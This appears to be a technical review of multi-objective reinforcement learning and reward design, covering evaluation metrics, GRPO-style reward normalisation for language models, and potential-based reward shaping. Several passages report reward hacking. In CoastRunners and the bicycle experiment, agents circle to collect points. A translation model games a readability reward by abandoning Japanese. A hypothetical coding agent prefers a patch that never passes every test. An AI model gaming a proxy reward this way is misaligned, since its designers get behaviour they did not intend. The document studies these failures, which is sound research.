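A reward can also be hard to reach because the agent earns nothing until it has made enough progress. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built test problems around a simulated city planner. At each step, the agent can add or remove one unit of production for a chosen demand, such as food, and then receives a reward for each objective based on current production. As with CAPQL, the agent takes the objectives' weights as input.

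Problem 1c, one of the hardest, has two demands and two objectives. The table shows the rewards, calculated from the problem's formulas, when the agent produces nothing for the first demand.

| Units produced for the second demand | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

An agent that increases production one unit at a time loses most of the first reward before it earns any of the second. If it stops at four units, it has given up 13.7 on the first objective and gained nothing on the second. Jiang and colleagues found that their agents often did this, producing too little to reach the threshold and wasting resources.

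The experiments tested four algorithms with five random seeds each and compared their hypervolume with the best possible value. The four averaged between 89 and 100 per cent of that value on a simpler problem with smooth rewards, but only between 7 and 28 per cent on Problem 1c. The best algorithm there used PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

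The method of combining rewards may have made the second objective easier to ignore. The PPO agent used a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation, which penalises the agent for falling short of the best value seen so far on each objective. Until the agent first passes the threshold, the best value it has seen for the second objective is 0, so it has no measured shortfall on that objective, however much weight the user gives it.

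Problem 1c doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because its Pareto front is also concave and its rewards change sharply. The second reward is available in only a few situations, but once the agent passes the threshold, it receives that reward at every step. Jiang and colleagues also don't train an agent on the second objective alone. The problem shows how one reward can discourage the steps needed to reach another, but not how much of the failure comes from that effect.

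In Problem 2c, one objective gives a much sparser signal than the other. Jiang and colleagues report that agents can fail to reach the sparser objective's highest values. The four algorithms averaged between 9 and 75 per cent of the best possible hypervolume. The PPO agent reached 61 per cent on Problem 2c and 99 per cent on another problem with the same number of demands and objectives.

### When good scores hide bad policies

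Hypervolume can make a neglected objective hard to notice. In Problem 1c, the reference point is zero on both objectives, so a policy that earns nothing on one of them adds no hypervolume. A user who cares only about the first objective would want the policy that earns (19.1, 0), but finding it doesn't increase the agent's hypervolume.

The same problem affects one of PRISM's apparent successes. With GPI-PD on the half-cheetah, PRISM had a higher hypervolume than dense rewards (22,400 compared with 18,000) but a much lower expected utility (99.9 compared with 164.8). Van der Knaap and colleagues attribute the lower utility to limited tuning, but the reference point may also explain why the two metrics disagree. A fast policy with returns of (400, −150) adds no hypervolume because its energy return is below the reference point's −100, but with equal weights its utility is 125. The agents with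 dense rewards may have learned more policies like this.

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that hypervolume also favours balanced policies. With a reference point of −100 for both objectives, a policy at (50, 50) covers an area of 22,500, while one at (100, 0) covers 20,000. The less balanced policy may still be better if the rare objective matters most.

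A high hypervolume doesn't guarantee that most of an agent's policies are good. On one of Jiang and colleagues' five-objective problems, the PSL algorithm reached 99 per cent of the best possible hypervolume. But only 22 per cent of its solutions were on the Pareto front of its own set, so for most choices of weights, the agent had learned a better solution than the one it used.

Expected utility doesn't reveal this failure because it is calculated as if the agent always used the best policy in its set. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested how misleading the metric can be by training agents on three games. One agent took the weights as an input and two ignored them. On *Snake* and a team battle game, an agent that ignored the weights had the highest hypervolume and expected utility.

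They propose measuring the rank correlation between an objective's weight and the return the agent earns on it. A correlation of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, and 0 means the two have no consistent relationship. In *Tetris*, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the battle game, the correlation was 0.74 for experience points but only 0.06 for the tower reward, so giving that objective more weight did not consistently raise its return. In *Snake*, the correlation for eating corpses was −0.66, so the agent tended to earn less of this reward as its weight increased.

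Jiang and colleagues use a similar correlation but average it over the objectives, which can hide an objective that the agent ignores. A separate correlation for each objective would be more useful in experiments like those with PRISM. It could show whether a hopper or walker moves further when forward motion has more weight, or whether the agent has learned much the same behaviour whatever the weights.

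## Language models trained on several rewards

Language models can also respond weakly to a change in reward weights, partly because of how the most common training method combines several rewards into one update.

### Comparing responses within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a language model without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, usually between 4 and 16. The algorithm adds up the rewards for each response and compares the total with the rest of the group:

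advantage = (total reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's totals.

Responses with positive advantages become more likely, and responses with negative advantages become less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. Suppose the first response earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same because the standard deviation also doubles.

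Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. The second response now gets an advantage of 0.71 for earning one reward and 1.41 for earning both. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

With two responses, GRPO still prefers the better one and loses only the size of the difference between them. In larger groups, the order of the steps can change which response ranks highest. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and another 1 if it is short.

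| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.5 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats the first three answers as equally good. GDPO prefers the correct one, because only one answer in the group was correct while two were short. The rarer a success is within a group, the more standard deviations its reward is above the group's average.

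Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose a software tool and fill in its parameters. The format reward is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for GRPO. It produced the correct format in 80.7 per cent of responses, compared with 76.3 per cent for GRPO. The gains were smaller on the 3-billion-parameter model.

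Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger number of distinct advantages, but that can't be the whole explanation. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also gives totals of 1 and 2 different advantages, yet the model trained this way never learned the format, scoring 0 per cent.

The different ranges of the two rewards may explain this failure. When all the responses to a prompt have the same correctness score, the division turns a one-point difference in format into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, format differences are small compared with the correctness differences on other prompts.

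### When a reward's weight cancels out

Dividing by the standard deviation can also strengthen a proxy. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, two of them are short, and each short answer earns a reward of w. The totals are w, w, 0 and 0. Their differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to w, so w cancels in the division. The short answers get an advantage of 0.87 whether w is 1 or 0.01.

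A designer might give a proxy a small weight to keep it from dominating training. The small weight does not limit the proxy's influence in groups where every attempt fails, which may be most groups on a hard task.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested the effect on agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. Besides a reward for success, the agents earned a small one for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. The advantages in failed groups were about the same size at all three weights, and each agent ended with a success rate of 1 per cent or less.

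When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, success rose to 51.6 per cent, about the same as the 49.5 per cent for an agent with no prediction reward. The division had therefore ruined this agent's performance, though it seems to have helped the tool-calling model learn its format. It amplifies whichever reward varies within a group, whether the designer wants to strengthen that reward or keep it small.

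GDPO avoids the cancellation by normalising each reward separately before applying the weight. Wang's agents didn't collapse with this method, but their success rates of 27.9 and 32.1 per cent were still below those of comparable agents without the prediction reward.

Amplifying rare successes can make training unstable. If one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.75, even if it was correct by luck. *TRiMS* (2026) reports that such large advantages caused instability when a strict length limit left few correct answers. Its remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives groups with a single success less influence.

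### Rewards with a large spread

Liu and colleagues were not the first to normalise each reward separately. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed it to keep rewards that vary a lot from dominating the others. They show that, in a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. The numerator is the covariance that appears in the covariance law. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ.

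Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total with a standard deviation of 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly optimises the second. The correlations are almost the same for two 0-or-1 rewards if the model earns the first in 1 per cent of its responses and the second in 50 per cent, because their standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.50. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

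A reward's large spread can also be pure noise. In one experiment, the agent chose among 50 actions, each with a hidden quality. Three rewards measured that quality with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also fell slightly whenever the first rose. GRPO learned slowly from the two less noisy rewards or failed to learn from them, while MO-GRPO improved on all three. The noisiest reward seems to have crowded out the others. GRPO wasn't trading one reward off against another, because the same action was best for all three.

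The translation results have a different explanation. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the translations with those from before this training. These are the figures for Llama 3.2.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Sum | Share of comparisons won |
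|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its answers, written in simple English, had a readability score of 0.99.

GRPO also earned the highest sum of the two scores, on this model and on the two others tested. It therefore found a better policy for the reward it was given, but that reward did not properly measure translation quality. MO-GRPO produced better translations because normalisation changed the training objective.

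A test with English-to-Chinese translation supports this reading, because correcting the reward removed most of the difference between GRPO and MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, the share of such answers from the GRPO model fell from 68.7 to 1.2 per cent. Its win rate in comparisons rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0 per cent.

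In another test, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when the rewards conflict and both matter, but they acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when one objective should take priority over another, such as safety over style.

### Easy rewards and low weights

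Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned it almost every time within about 100 steps. Its correctness fell during those steps, then recovered.

They then lowered the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4 per cent, and 85.6 per cent of its responses were over the limit.

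| Weight on length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the model broke the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often maximises the easier one unless the harder one has enough extra weight to make up for the difference in difficulty.

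The incentives may explain the result just as well. A response that goes over the limit loses the length reward, so going over increases the expected total reward only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the weight on length. At a weight of 0.25, the extra reasoning would have to add more than 25 percentage points. With GDPO at that weight, the share of responses over the limit fell from 85.6 to 3.9 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than one point. So for most problems, staying within the limit gave a higher expected reward at every weight in the table.

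Liu and colleagues give the length reward only when the answer is also correct, as earlier work had done. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time with a short answer and 40 per cent of the time with a long one. With equal weights, the original rewards average 1.1 for short answers and 0.4 for long ones. Under the new rule, the average for short answers falls to 0.2, so the model gets more reward by writing long ones.

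On AIME, the conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, which is higher than the untrained model's. It also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, and the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. Averaged over five sets of problems, accuracy rose from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent with GDPO and stayed at 68.3 per cent with GRPO.

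Under the original reward, which weighted correctness and length equally, the more accurate model would have averaged 1.45 on AIME (0.577 for correctness and 0.877 for length), compared with 1.53 for the model trained on that reward. The designers improved accuracy by changing the reward so that a different policy scored highest.

Changing the weights also had more effect when the length reward depended on correctness. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of GRPO's responses that exceeded the length limit from 29.2 to 51.2 per cent. With GDPO, the share rose from 12.3 to 32.8 per cent, but almost all of that increase came from the first reduction, to 0.75.

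If the model never solves a problem, the condition withholds the easy reward for it, which removes a distraction but leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

### How often a reward gives the model something to learn

GDPO makes rewards equally influential only within groups where they all vary. If every response in a group gets the same score on a reward, that reward's advantages are all zero for the group. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call a group active for a reward if its responses get different scores on that reward, and the share of such groups the active-group density.

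For a 0-or-1 reward, a group is active only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each of G responses succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

In a group of four responses to the same prompt, the chance that some earn a reward and others don't is 0.039 if each response earns it with probability 0.01, and 0.75 if that probability is 0.3. In a batch of 512 prompts, the model can therefore learn from the rarer reward in about 20 groups and from the more frequent one in about 385.

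Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's total influence by summing its squared advantages over the batch. Normalisation makes this sum G − 1 in each active group of size G, or 3 in a group of four. The total is therefore about 60 for the rarer reward and about 1,155 for the more common one.

DARA multiplies the rarer reward's advantages by a weight that makes the two rewards' total squared advantages equal. Because the weight is squared too, it must be the square root of the ratio of the densities, √(0.75/0.039), or about 4.4. DARA recalculates the weights for each batch and caps them, at 5 in the maths experiments, to keep a few lucky successes from dominating. A reward that doesn't vary within any group keeps a weight of 1, since no weight would make it informative.

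The method has two versions. DARA-Sym applies the weight to all of a reward's advantages. DARA-Asym applies it only to the positive ones, so that a correct but overlong answer doesn't receive a larger penalty for its length.

"Sparse" has a different meaning here than in the robot experiments. Zheng and colleagues call a reward sparse if it seldom differs between responses to the same prompt, even though it arrives no later than the others. DARA doesn't address delayed rewards or help identify which part of a response earned the reward.

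Larger groups also help with this kind of sparsity. With 2,048 responses per step, a designer can use 512 groups of four or 64 groups of 32. At p = 0.01, a group of 32 is active 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for a group of four. The batch contains about 20 successes either way, but each one stands out more in a group of 32. As a result, the more common reward's total influence is 3.6 times as large as the rarer one's, instead of 19 times.

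Zheng and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses on tool calling while keeping the total number of responses fixed. Every method learned the format sooner with larger groups. GDPO learned it slowly and unreliably with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 and 32. DARA learned it faster than GRPO and GDPO at every group size.

### Format came after correctness

The main tool-calling experiment used groups of four and ran each method five times. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with the two versions of DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. The table shows the average test scores after 100 steps.

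| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.5% | 81.0% | 52.6% | 88.8% |
| GDPO | 50.4% | 97.1% | 53.7% | 96.6% |
| DARA-Asym | 50.6% | 97.9% | 53.6% | 96.5% |
| DARA-Sym | 51.2% | 97.6% | 54.2% | 97.2% |

Most of the final improvement over GRPO came from normalising the rewards separately. DARA's extra weighting mainly made learning faster. At step 60, both versions of DARA produced the right format in 96 per cent of the smaller model's responses, while no other method had passed 90.1 per cent. By step 100, GDPO had almost caught up.

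The format reward was the one that needed help. The models learned to call the right tool, which most people would say matters more, before they learned to arrange the response correctly. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order on this task with GRPO. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and format stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped rising.

Partial credit probably explains the order. A response earns some of the correctness reward for naming the right tool, some for the right parameter names and some for the right values. Two imperfect responses therefore often have different scores, and the model can learn from the difference. The format reward is all or nothing, and in Zheng and colleagues' tests the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model got the format right in only 0.23 per cent of responses. At that rate, fewer than one in 100 groups of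 four responses would contain a success.

So the order of learning depended on how often each reward gave a useful signal, not on how important it was. The easy reward can also be the less important one, as length was in the maths experiments. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that models trained to classify images may learn the format early, and argues that the format reward then dominates the total. The format reward can dominate only while responses still differ in format, because GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels any reward that every response earns.

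Zheng and colleagues also added a third reward to the tool-calling task, for limiting reasoning to 16 words. With GDPO, the share of responses in the right format fell from 97.1 to 94.4 per cent, and from 91.4 to 83.2 per cent on multi-turn tasks. With DARA-Asym it fell from 97.9 to 96.9 per cent, and with DARA-Sym it barely changed. They conclude that DARA keeps a new objective from crowding out the others.

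But with GRPO, format compliance rose from 81.0 to 88.0 per cent. The third reward may have helped because it partly rewards format too. A response earns it only if the markers around the reasoning are present, which the required format also demands. The results are averages of five runs with two rewards and three runs with three rewards, so a change of one or two points may be chance.

### Extra weight for a reward the model has nearly mastered

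The formula for active groups gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a reward that succeeds 99 per cent of the time is informative as rarely as one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. DARA gives both the same extra weight.

This happened in Zheng and colleagues' maths experiments, which used the same 4,000-token limit as Liu and colleagues'. As the models learned to keep to the limit, fewer groups contained both a short and an overlong answer, and DARA raised the weight on length. DeepSeek-R1-7B reached 99 per cent compliance in training after 56 steps with DARA-Asym and 50 with DARA-Sym, compared with 142 for GDPO. The methods differed little up to 80 per cent compliance.

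The table shows this model's average scores on five sets of problems after 50 steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Over limit | Correct and within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.7% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| GRPO | 58.3% | 9.7% | 56.7% |
| GDPO | 57.5% | 6.8% | 56.5% |
| DARA-Asym | 58.3% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| DARA-Sym | 56.0% | 1.1% | 55.8% |

Every method left the model less accurate than before training. DARA-Sym gave the best compliance with the length limit but the lowest accuracy. The last column shows that training worked if the designer wants correct answers of limited length. But if length is a proxy for efficiency and correctness matters most, DARA-Sym put its extra weight on length when it should have put it on correctness.

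A comparison with fixed weights shows how much of the effect comes from weighting length more heavily. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues fixed the weight on length at 5 and left the rest of DARA-Asym unchanged. This lowered the share of responses over the length limit from 4.2 to 3.1 per cent, and accuracy from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent. In this one comparison, raising the weight only when the length reward becomes less informative therefore seems to reduce accuracy less than keeping it high throughout training.

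### Other rules for setting the weights

Several other methods published in 2026 build on GDPO. SAW, by He and colleagues, weights each reward by its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean. SA-MRPO, described by Zheng and colleagues, weights each reward by how far its average is from the maximum. The table shows the weight these rules give a 0-or-1 reward, relative to the weight of one that succeeds in 30 per cent of responses. It assumes groups of four, no caps and the simplest setting of SA-MRPO.

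| Method | Reward succeeds 1% of the time | Reward succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1 | 1 |
| DARA | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| SAW | 6.5 | 0.07 |
| SA-MRPO | 1.4 | 0.01 |

The methods give a rare success at least as much weight as a common one, but they differ in how they treat a reward the model has almost mastered. He and colleagues argue that the remaining variation in such a reward is mostly noise. In their example, GDPO turns differences of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score into advantages of 1.41, almost as large as those of a reward the model is still learning. Their argument is more convincing for a graded score with random error than for a strict rule, such as a safety requirement, where the last 1 per cent of failures may be the ones that matter.

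*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) weights each normalised reward by its standard deviation within the group. This undoes the normalisation, so DVAO ranks the responses in a group exactly as GRPO does. In the example with four maths answers, it would again treat the correct answer and the two short ones as equally good. However, its advantages are smaller than GRPO's when the rewards conflict, which should make training more stable.

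Zheng and colleagues' comparison also includes GD²PO-Hard, which drops any response that scores above average on one reward and below average on another. In the same example, it would discard the only correct answer because that answer is long. They also describe RVPO, which emphasises whichever reward is lowest, and SMOPD, which trains a specialist model for each reward and then merges what the specialists have learned.

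These methods tend to do better in their own designers' experiments than in other people's. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DVAO was less accurate than GDPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model (48.6 per cent against 50.4) but slightly more accurate on the larger one. In tests by He and colleagues, SAW raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent on the smaller model and from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent on the larger. Plain GRPO scored 36.3 per cent on the larger model, beating GDPO, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that GDPO did better than GRPO.

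The largest disagreement is about GDPO. Jiang, Song and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B-Base with rewards for accuracy and length. Accuracy fell from 33.3 per cent before training to 14.7 per cent after, while 99.99 per cent of responses were within the length limit. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 25.8 to 13.4 per cent.

GDPO failed to optimise the combined reward. With equal weights, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model would have earned 1.28 per response, the GDPO model 1.15, and a model trained on a plain weighted sum of the same rewards 1.45. The weighted-sum model's accuracy was 46.3 per cent. Separate normalisation alone is unlikely to be the cause, because a version that normalised each reward separately but omitted the final step across the batch reached 45.4 per cent accuracy. The failure may come from that final step or from the settings of this experiment.

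## Rewards for intermediate steps

Changing the weights can't help with a reward the agent never receives. Designers often add rewards for progress towards the long-term goal, which researchers call reward shaping. These extra rewards are dense and easy to get, so the agent may learn to collect them and never reach the goal.

### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

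Suppose the reward is proportional to the ground gained, with no penalty for ground lost, and the goal is far away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of the lap and 60 metres further away during the other. Each lap therefore earns the same reward as 60 metres of real progress, and the agent can ride any number of laps.

Later accounts differ on what the agent was rewarded for. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, say it was staying balanced. Klassen (2016) quotes the original passage in his lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and it describes a reward for riding towards the goal.

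OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for moving around the course. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

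DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But the score included no separate reward for finishing, so the targets had nothing to crowd out. The reward itself favoured the proxy, since according to OpenAI the agent scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without making circles profitable. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

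F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, a potential-based shaping reward equals the change in potential. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when the potential falls back.

Klassen illustrates the idea with a bicycle on a small loop. In a version with three states, the agent moves from A to B to C. From C, it can return to A or go to the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B and from B to C. Another assigns potentials of 0, 3 and 6 to A, B and C, and 0 to the goal.

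| Move | Original reward | With the bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to the goal | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| One full lap | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| A to the goal by the shortest route | 98 | 104 | 98 |

With the bonus, the agent earns more from 35 laps than from going straight to the goal, and it earns the most by circling forever. Potentials instead give each lap a net reward of −3, as in the original task.

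The same cancellation happens on any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential cancels except the first and the last. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starts in the same state, so their returns all shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. This is true however badly the designer chooses the potentials.

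With a discount factor below 1, the extra rewards around a loop no longer add up to zero, but the result still holds if the agent never stops. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at B and circles forever loses 0.813 in extra rewards on its first lap and less on each later one. Its total loss is 3, the same as for an agent that goes from B straight to the goal.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks with finite episodes, the potential of every final state must be 0. Otherwise the agent keeps the potential of its last state and could earn more reward by waiting in a high-potential state until time runs out.

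Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of a different form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, though it may be harmless in a particular task. In the three-state loop, with a bonus of 0.5 per move towards the goal, each lap would still reduce the agent's total reward by 2, so going to the goal would remain the best choice.

Potential-based rewards can't fix a reward that already favours the proxy. A designer could use a boat's distance along the CoastRunners course as its potential, but if this were added to the game's score, circling in the lagoon would still be the better policy. The designer would have to replace the points for targets with a reward for finishing, and could then use the potential to help the agent learn to finish.

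### How quickly the agent learns

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it sooner. Mannion and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning.

The ideal potential of a state is the return the agent can expect if it acts optimally from that state. With that potential, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns wouldn't need to train the agent, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In one grid world, a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They assumed the agent would get about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, and set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8.

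In another grid world, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with the number of flags collected. Because the state recorded which flags the agent had, the agent couldn't earn a reward for the same flag twice.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards. It also derives how adding a constant to the potentials can help.

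Suppose a robot is 10 metres from its goal, moves one metre per step and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step towards the goal earns 1.09, a step away loses 0.89 and standing still earns 0.10. The discounted total of these extra rewards is 10 whether the robot stands still forever or walks to the goal. But if its value estimates start at 0, it may at first learn that standing still is worthwhile. Raising the potential by 10 everywhere except at the goal removes the reward for standing still at this distance. The robot then loses 9 on the step that reaches the goal, which could hide a small goal reward.

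*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) points out that potential-based rewards leave the exact policy gradient unchanged. For algorithms that follow this gradient, shaping can therefore speed up learning only by improving the estimates used in each update. Those estimates also depend on the network, the settings and the exploration method, any of which can keep a robot from finding the best policy in a reasonable time.

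### Shaping several objectives

Mannion and colleagues extend the theorem to agents with several reward channels. The designer gives each channel c its own potential Φ_c, which shifts every policy's return on that channel by the same amount, −Φ_c(s₀). Shaping therefore doesn't change which policies dominate others, and the Pareto front contains the same policies as before.

A designer could therefore shape the walking robot's rare distance reward, but not its energy penalty, without changing their effective weights. This may help if the robot stands still because it hasn't discovered how to walk. But if standing still has the highest weighted return, shaping won't change that.

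When the utility function is non-linear, shaping can change which policy the agent chooses, even if it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two returns, and the agent can choose between policies that earn (4, 1) and (2, 2). The second is better. If shaping adds 3 to the second return of both policies, they earn (4, 4) and (2, 5), and the first now has the higher utility. Both policies are still on the Pareto front, but the agent would choose the wrong one unless the designer subtracts the 3 before calculating utility.

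### Partial credit for language agents

Potential-based rewards have no effect on a language model trained with standard GRPO, which doesn't discount rewards. The extra rewards in every response add up to −Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential function and s₀ is the prompt, so subtracting the group average removes them. Rewards for partial progress only affect training if they change the differences in total reward between responses, and that can also change which response is best.

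For example, suppose a coding agent's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes. A quick patch always passes eight of the ten tests. A full rewrite passes all ten 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise. The average reward is 0.8 for the patch and 0.6 for the rewrite, so the agent gets more reward by choosing the patch, even though it never passes every test. Adding a bonus b for passing every test raises the rewrite's average reward to 0.6(1 + b), which exceeds 0.8 if b is more than a third.

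Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent uses search tools to plan a trip. A plan succeeds only if it follows every commonsense rule, such as not inventing hotels or repeating restaurants, and meets all of the user's constraints, such as a budget or no flights. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model than those in the study, succeeded on 11.8 per cent of requests.

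The first reward adds up the share of commonsense checks passed, the share of user constraints met, a point for a perfect result in each category and a point for overall success. The second, partly sparse reward keeps only the three all-or-nothing points. The third is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The fourth uses the first reward for two passes through the training data and the second for the next two, then uses the third. All four rewards arrive once, at the end, including the first, which Wu and colleagues call dense. They differ in how much credit an imperfect plan earns.

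Before this training, the models learned to imitate 1,198 successful plans from a stronger model. GRPO training then used 1,000 new requests, with a group of eight attempts at each request. The table shows the share of plans that succeeded on 1,000 test requests.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| All scores (dense) | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
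| All-or-nothing points (partly sparse) | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Dense to sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, while the 7-billion-parameter model can learn directly from a dense reward. They also consider success-only rewards insufficient, since these never gave the best result. But the differences are small. The success-only reward came within 3.3 points of the best at every model size. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and they report only one score for each setting.

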